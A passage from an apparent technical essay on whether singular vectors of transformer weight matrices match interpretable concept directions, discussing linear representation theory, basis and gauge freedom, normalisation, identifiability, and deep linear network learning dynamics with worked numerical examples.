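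The direction for steering is l. Park and colleagues prove that l has a positive dot product with g and a zero dot product with the unembedding direction of every separable concept. Adding l to an activation therefore makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds of "roi" against "king".

A made-up model with two dimensions and four words shows how the two directions can differ.

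| Word | Unembedding vector | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| queen | (3, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| roi | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| reine | (4, 2) | 4 | 2 |

Both gender pairs differ by (2, 0), so the direction for measuring gender is (1, 0). Both language pairs differ by (1, 1). The steering direction for gender must be perpendicular to (1, 1), so it is (1, −1).

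Suppose a context has the activation (−0.5, −1). The model then gives "queen" a 27 per cent chance against "king", and "roi" an 18 per cent chance against "king". Adding (1, −1) raises the figure for "queen" to 73 per cent and leaves the figure for "roi" at 18 per cent. Adding the measuring direction (1, 0) also raises "queen" to 73 per cent, but it raises "roi" to 38 per cent, so the model becomes more likely to switch to French.

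So a concept that fits the definition perfectly can have two directions, which are 45 degrees apart in this example. Park and colleagues show that the two directions coincide under a particular choice of geometry, which they call the causal inner product, but training does not single out that choice.

Comparing singular vectors with a concept requires choosing between its steering direction and its measuring direction. Left singular vectors, which a layer writes, should be compared with the steering direction, and right singular vectors, which it reads, with the measuring direction. Token projection gives a cleaner list for the steering direction, (1, −1), because the four words split by gender alone. Along the measuring direction, (1, 0), the French words also score higher than their English counterparts.

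### How well real concepts fit

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Twenty-two were relations from a standard set of analogies, such as singular and plural; four were pairs of languages; and one was the difference between common and rare words. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the difference between the two words in a pair was much closer to the average difference for the other pairs than differences between random words were.

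The directions also worked for measuring and steering. A French⇒Spanish direction computed from single words separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, but the gender direction did not. With the prompt "Long live the", adding enough of the gender steering vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

These results support the definition only approximately, since being closer to parallel than random pairs is a much weaker condition than being parallel. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that the definition also requires pairs of single tokens, which excludes concepts like truthfulness, and that one pair can fit several concepts. "King" and "queen", for example, differ both in gender and in how they move in chess.

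### Why training might produce concept directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to explain why concepts should have directions. They start from a simplified picture of text in which a fixed set of two-valued concepts determines every word. The concepts may depend on one another. Each combination of values has its own token, so a token reveals the value of every concept. A context determines some of these values and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender. Their language model learns one free vector for each kind of context and one for each token, with no layers or attention.

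The first argument concerns contexts that leave a concept, such as gender, undetermined. Suppose the learned odds of male against female are the same in all such contexts, whatever values the other concepts take. The vector of any such context then has the same dot product with γ(queen) − γ(king) as with γ(woman) − γ(man). Two vectors that have the same dot product with every vector in a set have the same projection onto the set's span, so all the gender differences coincide when projected onto the span of these context vectors.

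The assumption holds when concepts are independent, but in ordinary text the odds of male versus female differ between a nurse and a king. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem gives no direction if male and female are equally likely, because the log-odds and the projections are then zero.

The second argument covers contexts that settle the concept's value, and it doesn't assume matching odds. After a context that settles gender as female, the probability of "king" should be zero. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training keeps lengthening the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king". That difference needs a positive dot product with the female context's vector and a negative one with the male context's vector, and many directions satisfy both conditions.

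Gradient descent nevertheless settles on one of them, a tendency known as its implicit bias. Earlier work had proved that for a loss of this shape, gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction, which separates the two contexts by the widest gap for a vector of given length. This direction depends only on the contexts, so every pair of words ends up with the same one. When the two context vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the direction is the female context minus the male context. Jiang and colleagues also prove that if the contexts are trained too, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the word differences and the context difference become parallel, which would make the measuring and steering directions the same.

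This is a real mechanism, but the proof covers only a small part of training. It deals with one concept, two contexts that reveal nothing else, a simplified exponential loss and an unlimited number of steps. It also assumes that every combination of concept values has its own token, which is very restrictive. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has room for only 15 two-valued concepts, because 16 would need 2¹⁶, or 65,536, tokens.

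In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, the predictions held almost exactly. The average cosine was at least 0.97, both between word differences for the same concept and between word differences and context differences. Jiang and colleagues report that concept directions still appeared when they left out some contexts or tokens, used fewer dimensions than concepts, or trained with a different optimiser.

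In LLaMA-2, the researchers averaged the difference in activations between sentences and their translations, then compared it with the 27 word directions. The French–Spanish difference was more similar to the matching word direction than to unrelated ones, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues call this strong validation, which seems too strong. A model that predicts French words after French text must give French contexts a larger dot product with French words, so some alignment would appear under almost any theory.

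### What later theorems add

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, dropped the requirement that a token reveal all its concepts. They prove that the final activation is approximately

f(x) ≈ A·[log p(c₁|x), log p(c₂|x), …] + b,

where each cᵢ is one complete combination of concept values, and A and b do not depend on the context. The activation is thus a linear function of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to the combinations. The proof assumes that the model has learned the true next-token probabilities and that the token vectors span the whole space. The text must also almost determine the concepts, although the individual tokens used in the proof must imply nearly the same concept probabilities as one another, so the context has to do most of the work. Nothing in the theorem forces A to give separate concepts perpendicular directions.

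Concept directions could still be accidents of one model, since models with different activations can make identical predictions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none of them. One such property is that the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest". This makes it less likely that such patterns are flukes. But equivalent models can be related by any invertible linear map on the relevant part of the space. These maps keep parallel lines parallel but may not preserve right angles, so the result doesn't carry over to singular vectors.

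All of these theorems rely on the softmax, so they apply to the last layer. But experiments usually find the clearest linear concepts in the middle layers, and most of the non-linear examples that Lee and colleagues list come from the last layer. They call this mismatch an open problem. The training data probably also matters. In one study they review, the linear relations were those whose words often occurred together in the training text. The relation between a country and its capital was linear, for example, while the relation between a company and its chief executive was not.

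### Concepts that one direction cannot hold

The days of the week form a cycle, and no straight line can put Sunday next to both Saturday and Monday while keeping the other days in order. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature needs several dimensions. It calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first kind, and dog breeds are an example of the second, because a given dog has only one breed. Any other feature of two or more dimensions is irreducible. Real activations never satisfy these conditions exactly, so the researchers measure how close they come.

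They then grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as counting forward from a given day.

A circle lies in a plane, so it fits the premise that concepts are directions or small subspaces, but it is harder to reconcile with labelled singular vectors. Seven points evenly spaced on a circle, one for each day of the week, vary equally in every direction of their plane. A matrix that preserves the circle's shape has equal singular values in that plane, so the SVD may return any two perpendicular axes there. If one axis ran through Monday, the scores along it would be 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90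 for Thursday and Friday. A labeller might well see a contrast between the start and the end of the working week that the model doesn't make.

Some representations don't fit into a small subspace in any useful sense. Lee and colleagues cite a recurrent network, an older type of language model, that stores the positions of tokens in concentric layers.

A nested concept such as "animal" has no natural opposite, unlike "male", so there are no obvious word pairs to define it. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) therefore represent such a concept as a vector with a definite length, and a category as a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a pyramid. They tested this on more than 900 nested concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. In their geometry, the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the vector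 for "animal".

The simplest vectors with this property are (1, 0, 0) for "animal", (1, 1, 0) for "mammal" and (1, 1, 1) for "dog". The cosine between "animal" and "dog" is 0.58, and between "mammal" and "dog" it is 0.82. Singular vectors are perpendicular to each other, so at most one of these three vectors could exactly match a singular vector. The singular vectors could instead match the steps from one concept to the next, but the last step, (0, 0, 1), distinguishes dogs from other mammals and isn't the concept "dog".

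The evidence for this geometry is disputed. Lee and colleagues note that random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that the same right angles and polytopes appear almost everywhere, even where no hierarchy exists. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) accepts that the hierarchical geometry is real but attributes it to word statistics, an explanation that doesn't require exact right angles.

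Correlated concepts can be confused even when each has a well-defined direction. Park, Choe and Veitch warn that if French text were mostly about men, a probe for French could also detect gender. Their word pairs avoid this problem, but the SVD has no comparable safeguard.

A layer can detect two concepts without error even when neither concept is one of its singular vectors. Suppose a layer reads one concept along a = (1, 0) and another along b = (0.6, 0.8), with equal strength, and writes them to two perpendicular outputs. Its right singular vectors are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), with singular values of 1.26 and 0.63. The first is an equal blend of the two concepts, with a cosine of 0.89 to each, and the second is along their difference, a − b.

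### Whether there is a fixed stock of concepts

Everything so far assumes that there is a list of concepts to look for. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, disputes this. It is hard to decide whether "dog" is one concept or a compound of breeds, and whether "greyhound" is a separate concept or a variation on "dog". A model could also use internal variables that match nothing in the text, much as a computer program counts how many times it has repeated a step, using a variable that makes sense only to someone who knows the program.

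The essay's deeper argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player must know how knights move, but this knowledge need not be stored as a rule. It can be implicit in habits that together produce legal moves. If language models hold some of their knowledge this way, no direction represents that knowledge, so no decomposition will find one.

A related objection is that a concept may have no fixed meaning outside its context. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) notes that most accounts treat concepts as static, and cites recent work on numbers which argues that stable relations across contexts make something a concept.

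One reply is that interpretability doesn't need a complete list. The essay accepts that many features are linear and objects only to the claim that all or nearly all of them are. Lee and colleagues' approach also avoids the problem, because once a researcher has specified a feature, a model, a layer and some text, they can test whether the feature is linear there. The Othello probes show that this can work even when the first guess at the feature is wrong.

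These replies are good enough for studying one concept at a time, but less useful for a general theory of singular vectors, which would have to predict the directions in advance. The theorems of Jiang, Liu and their colleagues can't solve this problem, because they assume that a set of concepts generates the text. They show how a model could come to represent those concepts linearly, and would apply equally to concepts that no person could name.

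### From activations to weights

Even if the first premise held without exception, so that every concept had its own direction in every layer, this would imply nothing about the singular vectors of the weights. Concept directions describe how activations vary with the text, while singular vectors describe what one matrix does to any vector, including vectors that never occur as activations. A layer that doesn't use gender can have singular vectors at any angle to the gender direction. A theorem connecting concept directions to singular vectors would also need to specify which concepts the matrix reads or writes, how strongly, and at what angles to one another. Park, Choe and Veitch say they leave a model's parameters and middle layers to future work.

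The unembedding matrix ought to be the easiest case, because word pairs define a concept through the differences between their rows in this matrix. In the four-word model above, gender and language both have exact directions. However, the right singular vectors of its unembedding matrix are about (0.87, 0.48) and (0.48, −0.87), and the token lists for both put the two female words first, so neither separates French from English. Subtracting the average row from all four rows leaves every prediction unchanged, because it shifts all the scores in a given context by the same amount. But it changes the singular vectors to about (0.97, 0.23) and (−0.23, 0.97), and the second token list then starts with the two French words.

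## Which directions a decomposition fixes

Subtracting the average row from an unembedding matrix changes its singular vectors but none of the model's predictions. More generally, many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour. This is a problem for the second premise, that a decomposition picks out directions the model fixes. If the singular vectors differ between these sets of weights, a theory has to explain why one set of vectors is the right one to interpret.

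This objection applies to the SVD because the SVD finds perpendicular vectors of length 1, so its results depend on how length and angle are defined. An inner product defines both. The usual one, the dot product, treats the d coordinate axes of activation space as perpendicular, with units of equal length. Researchers rarely defend this choice because it is so familiar, but a theory of singular vectors must include a reason for it.

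### The same scores with different singular vectors

Suppose a QK matrix W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), the first coordinate of an activation measures how much a token concerns animals, and the second measures how much it concerns places. The attention score between activations x and y is then 2x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, and the singular vectors of W are the two axes.

We can describe every activation in new coordinates, x′ = Ax, where A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The new first coordinate is the sum of the two old ones. To keep the scores the same, W has to become A⁻ᵀWA⁻¹, which has rows (2, −2) and (−2, 3). For example, x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1) originally score 2·3 + 2·1 = 8. In the new coordinates they are (3, 2) and (4, 1), and their score under the new matrix is also 8.

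The singular values, however, change from 2 and 1 to about 4.56 and 0.44, and the top singular vector becomes about (0.62, −0.79). A singular vector of a QK matrix is a set of weights for reading an activation, and the coordinate change turns the old top vector's weights, (1, 0), into (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) at length 1. The new top vector is 7 degrees away from that, and the new second vector is 52 degrees away from the transformed old second vector. In the original coordinates, the new top vector reads animals minus 0.28 times places, and the new second vector reads places plus 0.56 times animals, so a labeller would find that each vector now mixes the two concepts instead of matching one.

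Stretching a coordinate can remove the preferred directions. If we multiply the first coordinate by √2 and leave the second unchanged, W becomes the identity matrix. Both singular values are then 1, so any two perpendicular directions can serve as singular vectors.

OV matrices behave differently because they read from and write to the same space. Under the change x′ = Ax, an OV matrix M becomes AMA⁻¹. If Mv = λv, then (AMA⁻¹)(Av) = λ(Av), so each eigenvector v becomes Av and keeps its eigenvalue. For example, if M has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) and A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the new matrix has rows (2, −1) and (0, 1). Its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are A times the eigenvectors of M, but its singular values are about 2.29 and 0.87 instead of 2 and 1.

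That is a good reason to prefer eigenvectors for OV matrices, but some eigenvalues may be complex, in which case the matrix rotates vectors within a plane instead of stretching them along a line. A QK matrix is also square, but it transforms differently under a change of basis, so its eigenvectors in one basis don't generally correspond to its eigenvectors in another.

Cosines, the usual test of whether a singular vector aligns with a feature, are just as sensitive to a change of coordinates. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) inserted invertible coordinate changes before the last layer of two small image classifiers and adjusted that layer to compensate. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine between two activations changed by 0.13 on average in a network that recognised handwritten digits and by 0.05 in one trained on small photographs.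 The compensation was possible because only a linear layer followed the coordinate change, which is not usually the case in a transformer.

### Freedom inside an attention head

An attention head's query and key matrices can change together without affecting its attention scores. The query matrix W_Q turns the attending token's activation into a query, a list of perhaps 64 numbers, and the key matrix W_K turns the attended token's activation into a key of the same length. The score is the dot product of the two. For any invertible 64 by 64 matrix Λ, replacing W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with Λ⁻ᵀW_K leaves every score the same, because Λ cancels out. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that this also holds for heads with bias terms, as long as the biases change in the same way. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes the same kind of change for the value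 and output matrices.

As a result, the singular vectors of W_Q or W_K alone are not meaningful. Suppose W_Q is diagonal with entries 1 and 5, and W_K is diagonal with entries 2 and 0.2. Their product W_QᵀW_K is diagonal with entries 2 and 1. The query matrix stretches the second axis most, while the key matrix stretches the first. If both matrices instead had entries √2 and 1, both would stretch the first axis most, but the product would be the same, so the head's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either version. The head's behaviour does fix the subspace of the residual stream that each matrix reads from, because Λ only mixes the rows of W_Q among themselves.

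*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) considers grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. It proves that, once the coordinates of the residual stream are fixed, two such layers that compute the same function must have equal QK and OV products, and their separate matrices can differ only by invertible factors like Λ. The proof requires full-rank matrices, a different QK product in every head and no OV product equal to zero.

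Many newer models, including the Llama family, use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the tokens' positions. The score then depends on W_QᵀR(τ)W_K, where R(τ) is a rotation set by the distance τ between the two tokens. Yao and colleagues note that this reduces the freedom to choose Λ but still leaves room for uneven stretching. Because of the rotation, the head also has a different QK matrix for each distance. The product W_QᵀW_K describes only a token attending to itself, and its singular vectors need not match those of the matrix for a token ten positions back.

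Yao and colleagues give a practical example of the problem. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosine similarity between them. It could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that produce identical outputs. The method may still work well on existing models, but cosine similarity can't fully explain why.

Training may not choose among the equivalent versions at random. A penalty on squared weights, for example, favours the version in which W_Q and W_K share each singular value of the product equally. In that version, the input directions of W_Q are the left singular vectors of the product, and those of W_K are the right ones. The separate spectra that *Small Singular Values Matter* compared with random matrices may therefore reflect training, but it is still safer to get the directions from the product.

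### What normalisation rules out

The first example used skewed coordinates for the residual stream itself, where a transformer allows much less freedom in the choice of coordinates. Most transformers normalise the residual-stream vector before each layer uses it. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so every normalised vector has the same length. LayerNorm first subtracts the average entry from each entry.

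Skewing interferes with normalisation. The matrix A leaves (1, 0) at length 1, lengthens (0, 1) from 1 to 1.41, and shortens (1, −1) from 1.41 to 1. Normalisation would then rescale the three vectors by different factors, and no single matrix in the next layer could correct all of them. Rotations don't cause this problem because they don't change any lengths.

*Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) shows that in a transformer with LayerNorm, the permitted changes to the residual stream are rotations that keep the vector (1, 1, …, 1) fixed. That direction is special because LayerNorm subtracts the average. All layers must share the same rotation, but the change made inside a head can differ from layer to layer.

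Singular vectors turn with any such rotation, so normalisation largely rescues the method. In the QK and OV products of a real transformer, the change that mixed animals with places isn't possible, and the singular vectors are as well defined as the residual stream.

Normalisation does not fully settle the singular vectors, however, because most models then multiply each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Merging the gains into the next weight matrix leaves the output unchanged but changes the matrix's singular vectors. Suppose a layer reads the stream through a matrix with diagonal entries 2 and 1, and the gains are 1 and 3. The merged matrix has diagonal entries 2 and 3, so the top direction switches from animals to places. Merging is the more sensible convention, because the merged matrix acts directly on vectors of equal length, but researchers have to state which matrix they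 decomposed. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) leaves changes to normalisation and the residual path out of its main evidence because such details make those changes approximate or dependent on the implementation.

Normalisation shows only that the dot product matters to the computation. It doesn't make the vectors for unrelated concepts perpendicular or the vectors for important concepts long, and singular vectors would need a property like these to track meaning.

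### What the outputs determine

Perhaps the model's predictions could settle the geometry. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that they do so only in part. Their theorem covers any model that computes the probability of a word y after a context x from the dot product f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the final activation and g(y) is the word's vector. BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 all have this form. The proof is short:

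1. Suppose two models, (f, g) and (f*, g*), give identical probabilities. Then they agree on the ratio between the probabilities of any two words a and b.
2. Taking logarithms gives (g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g*(a) − g*(b))·f*(x) for every context x.
3. If the activations have d dimensions, choose d pairs of words and put their differences into two square matrices, L and L*. This gives Lᵀf(x) = L*ᵀf*(x).
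4. If both matrices are invertible, then f(x) = Mf*(x), where M is a fixed invertible matrix that doesn't depend on the context.

Step 4 contains the main condition, diversity, which requires d word pairs whose differences point in independent directions in both models. This is easy to satisfy with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions.

Marconato and colleagues removed the diversity condition and allowed the two models to have different widths. Linear maps then connect only the parts of the vectors that contribute to the dot products. Any other part of an activation can differ arbitrarily, even non-linearly. The predictions still fix the number of contributing dimensions, which must be the same in both models.

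The theorem permits any invertible M, including one that makes the columns of the unembedding matrix perpendicular and equally long. All the matrix's singular values would then be equal, and the decomposition would not single out any direction. A model's predictions don't rule this out, so predictions alone can't explain why one singular vector of the unembedding matrix corresponds to adverbs and another to programming terms.

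Normalisation also narrows the choice here. If a model uses RMSNorm and the gains are merged into the unembedding matrix, every final activation has the same length. When two such models have the same width and meet the diversity condition, M must map vectors of that length to vectors of the same length. If the contexts are varied enough, only rotations and reflections do this. The predictions and the architecture together therefore fix the lengths and angles that the predictions alone leave open.

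Real models meet these conditions only roughly. Marconato and colleagues point out that a model of fixed width may be unable to express the true probabilities of text, and that a softmax gives every sequence some probability, even those that never occur. They also set aside the possibility that training gets stuck before reaching the best solution. Roeder and colleagues trained two small word-prediction models with two-dimensional activations and found that a linear map brought the two sets of activations close together. They report close agreement for small dimensions and large datasets. None of this applies to the middle layers, which the theorems don't cover.

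Another, simpler defence of singular vectors is that training returns one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model people use, even if other weights could have done the same job. Yao and colleagues accept this, but add that any stronger claim requires showing that the geometry is stable across random starting points and training runs. It could be stable, because training can update equivalent versions of a model differently. For instance, doubling W_Q and halving W_K leaves a head's function unchanged but halves the gradient for W_Q and doubles the gradient for W_K.

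### An inner product from the vocabulary

Park and colleagues tried to choose the inner product by its meaning. They start from the idea that causally separable concepts, such as gender and language, ought to be perpendicular. Any inner product with this property is a causal inner product. To find one, they assume that if one draws a word at random from the vocabulary, counting each word once, the values of two such concepts are uncorrelated. Learning that the word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Their choice is then

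⟨g, h⟩ = gᵀCov(γ)⁻¹h,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors.

This works exactly in the four-word model with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). The direction for measuring gender was (1, 0) and the direction for language was (1, 1). Their ordinary dot product is 1, but their causal inner product is 0. Multiplying (1, 0) by the inverse covariance gives (1, −1), the direction for steering gender.

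In LLaMA-2, most of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested were nearly perpendicular to each other under this inner product, except within groups of related concepts. Capitalisation, for example, was not perpendicular to most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns. But using the inverse covariance whitens the word vectors, which means they then vary equally in every direction. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argues that whitening alone makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. If even random vectors are nearly perpendicular after whitening, the concept pairs that are not perpendicular are more informative than those that are.

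The causal inner product is also not defined fully enough to determine the singular vectors. Requiring separable concepts to be perpendicular fixes the angles between their directions but not the lengths, so d scale factors remain free. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and say they have no principle for doing so. Other values would change the order of the singular values and, in general, the singular vectors.

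Applying this inner product to the unembedding matrix it comes from creates a further difficulty. After whitening, the four words form a square, which has the same variance in every direction. The same happens with a full vocabulary. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) points out that whitened vectors stay whitened under any rotation, so only statistics more detailed than the covariance could distinguish the axes. The SVD of the centred and whitened unembedding matrix therefore contains no information about directions.

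The causal geometry could still be useful for matrices that write to the residual stream. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* tries both the ordinary and the causal geometry on activations. In the causal version, the length of a change to an activation is how much it typically changes token scores, ignoring any shift common to all tokens. This measure of size is sensible near the end of a model, but an earlier layer may write information that later layers use and that barely affects token scores directly.

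### Weighting by the activations

Alternatively, one can weight directions by how much real activations vary along them. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations that reach a weight matrix W, this means decomposing WΣ^½ instead of W. A direction that W stretches strongly then gets little weight if the activations hardly vary along it.

This weighting also makes the result independent of the input coordinates. Under x′ = Ax, the weight matrix becomes WA⁻¹ and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, so WΣWᵀ, which determines the singular values and the output directions, stays the same. A proof in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016) includes the underlying fact that whitening a dataset after any invertible change gives the same result as whitening the original, up to a rotation. A QK matrix takes activations as input on both sides, so it needs a covariance for each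 side. If the animal and place coordinates in the first example were uncorrelated and varied equally, the weighted decomposition would recover the values 2 and 1 and the two clean concepts from either description. The theorem that Franco and colleagues prove for attention heads also works with whitened features.

Data-weighting makes the decomposition depend on the choice of texts as well as the weights, and a direction that matters only for rare inputs may disappear. The weighted output directions of an MLP or OV matrix are the main directions in which its outputs vary. They may therefore describe the statistics of the activations rather than the features the model uses, which is the confusion Apollo Research warned about.

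Comparing two directions in whitened coordinates has a different risk, because whitening shrinks the directions with the most variance and magnifies those with the least. In one image model studied in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026), the leading 95 of 768 directions accounted for roughly two thirds of the squared length of the image vectors. Whitening cuts that share to 95/768, or 12 per cent. *Opening the AI black box* (2024), which whitened the hidden states of small networks, left out directions with a variance below 0.1 because rescaling them caused instability.

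Small samples make this worse. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compared pairs of directions in a language model using a cosine weighted by the inverse covariance of 600 activations per layer. In a model with thousands of dimensions, 600 activations have no variation along most directions. The method adds 0.001 to every variance, so those directions get a large weight that is set by this constant.

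### Signs and nearly equal singular values

Even with a fixed inner product, the SVD leaves some choices open. One is the shared sign of u and v, which determines which end of a word list comes first. Flipping only one of the two vectors would change the matrix, so if an OV matrix reads "fire" at one end of v and writes "fire" at the matching end of u, that pairing is a real property of the head.

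Equal singular values, as in the circle of weekdays, cause a more serious ambiguity. If σ₁ = σ₂, rotating u₁ and u₂ within their plane, and v₁ and v₂ within theirs by the same angle, doesn't change the sum of the two terms.

Singular values that are close cause nearly the same problem as equal ones, because a small change to the matrix can turn their singular vectors a long way. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 0.99) has the two axes as its singular vectors. Changing both zeros to 0.02 turns those vectors by about 32 degrees. If the axes stood for animals and places, the new top singular vector would be 0.85 times animals plus 0.53 times places. The same change to the matrix with diagonal entries 2 and 1 turns its singular vectors by only about 1 degree, because its singular values are further apart. This is consistent with the Davis–Kahan theorem.

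A reader of the 2022 work on GPT-2 raised this problem. A plot of one OV matrix seemed to show nearly all its singular values at either about 10 or about 0. If so, the individual vectors would be mixed together and only the space they span would mean anything. One of the researchers replied that the plot was misleading because the sudden drop after the last of the 64 non-zero values dominated the logarithmic scale. Plotted on their own, the non-zero values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and none seemed close enough to its neighbours to cause instability.

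The reply rules out the worst case, but the singular values are still close together. If 64 values fall from 10 to 0.6 by the same proportion each time, each is about 4 per cent smaller than the one before. A disturbance like the one above, 2 per cent of the size of two neighbouring singular values, would still turn their vectors by roughly 20 degrees. Rounding errors are far too small to do this, but fine-tuning or a second training run might change the weights enough.

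The researcher also said that the singular values of MLP matrices follow a power law, so neighbouring values get closer together further down the list. If the values were proportional to 1/rank, the fiftieth and fifty-first would differ by only 2 per cent. Yet the researchers found readable themes in MLP matrices beyond the fiftieth vector. Either those vectors are more stable than such closely spaced singular values suggest, or the themes belong to groups of neighbouring vectors and would remain after some mixing within each group.

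## Deep linear networks: singular vectors that provably follow categories

The third premise is that training encodes the structure of the data in the singular vectors of the weights. This has been proved for one simple kind of network, the deep linear network. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) shows that when such a network learns the properties of animals and plants, its singular vectors separate broad categories first and narrower ones later.

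A deep linear network is a chain of weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them. With two matrices, it turns an input x into the output W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but using two changes how the network learns, because the update to each matrix depends on the other.

In the paper's main example, each input x identifies an item, such as a canary, and the correct output y lists the item's properties, such as flying. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's output and y. What the network learns depends on the input–output correlation matrix C, which is the average of yxᵀ over the examples. Each entry of C measures how strongly a property goes with an input.

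### How each direction grows

Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, that the learning rate is low, and that the weights start out small and about equally strong in both layers. The solution then follows in four steps:

1. W₁ changes at the rate W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁), and W₂ changes at the rate (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ. The difference C − W₂W₁ is the part of the data that the network has yet to learn.
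2. The SVD splits C into modes, s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where each v is a pattern across items and each u is a pattern across properties. If the weights start out aligned with these patterns, each mode grows without affecting the others. Small random weights are not aligned with them, but the terms that mix different modes die away during training, and simulations follow the formula closely.
3. Let c and d be the strengths of one mode in W₁ and W₂. Then c changes at the rate d(s − cd) and d at the rate c(s − cd), so if they start equal, they stay equal.
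4. The strength of the mode in the whole network, a = cd, therefore changes at the rate 2a(s − a).

If a₀ is the starting strength and the learning rate sets the unit of time, the solution is

a(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀).

This curve is S-shaped: the strength stays near zero for a long time, rises quickly and levels off at s. Early growth is exponential at the rate 2s, so modes with larger singular values rise sooner. In a linear network with only one matrix, a mode that starts near zero follows s(1 − e^(−t)) instead, and all modes reach half their final strength at the same time.

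Both networks end up with C as their overall matrix. Their final singular vectors match those of the data because the networks have fitted the data, regardless of depth. Depth makes a network learn the strongest modes first, so a deep network stopped early contains those modes and little else.

The starting weights also matter because many pairs of matrices have the same product but different singular vectors, as with an attention head's query and key matrices. Saxe and colleagues prove that training from small weights leads to the pair with the smallest total of squared weights. In that pair, the right singular vectors of W₁ are the v's and the left singular vectors of W₂ are the u's. Only a rotation of the hidden layer remains arbitrary. When the researchers started two networks from large weights, both learned the right product, but the similarities between items in the hidden layer differed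 from one network to the other.

### Canary, salmon, oak and rose

The paper's smallest dataset has four items with three properties each. One property is common to all four, one belongs to the item's category, and one is unique to the item.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
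| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each item has its own input unit, so C is this table times a constant, which affects the speed of learning but not the singular vectors. To find the right singular vectors, we count the properties that each pair of items shares. An item shares 3 properties with itself, 2 with the other member of its category and 1 with each item in the other category:

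| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The eigenvectors of this overlap matrix are the right singular vectors of the property table, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values. For example, multiplying the canary row by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and the other rows give 3, −3 and −3. So (1, 1, −1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. The full set of eigenvectors and eigenvalues is below, with the time each mode takes to grow from a strength of 0.0001 to half its final strength if the constant is 1.

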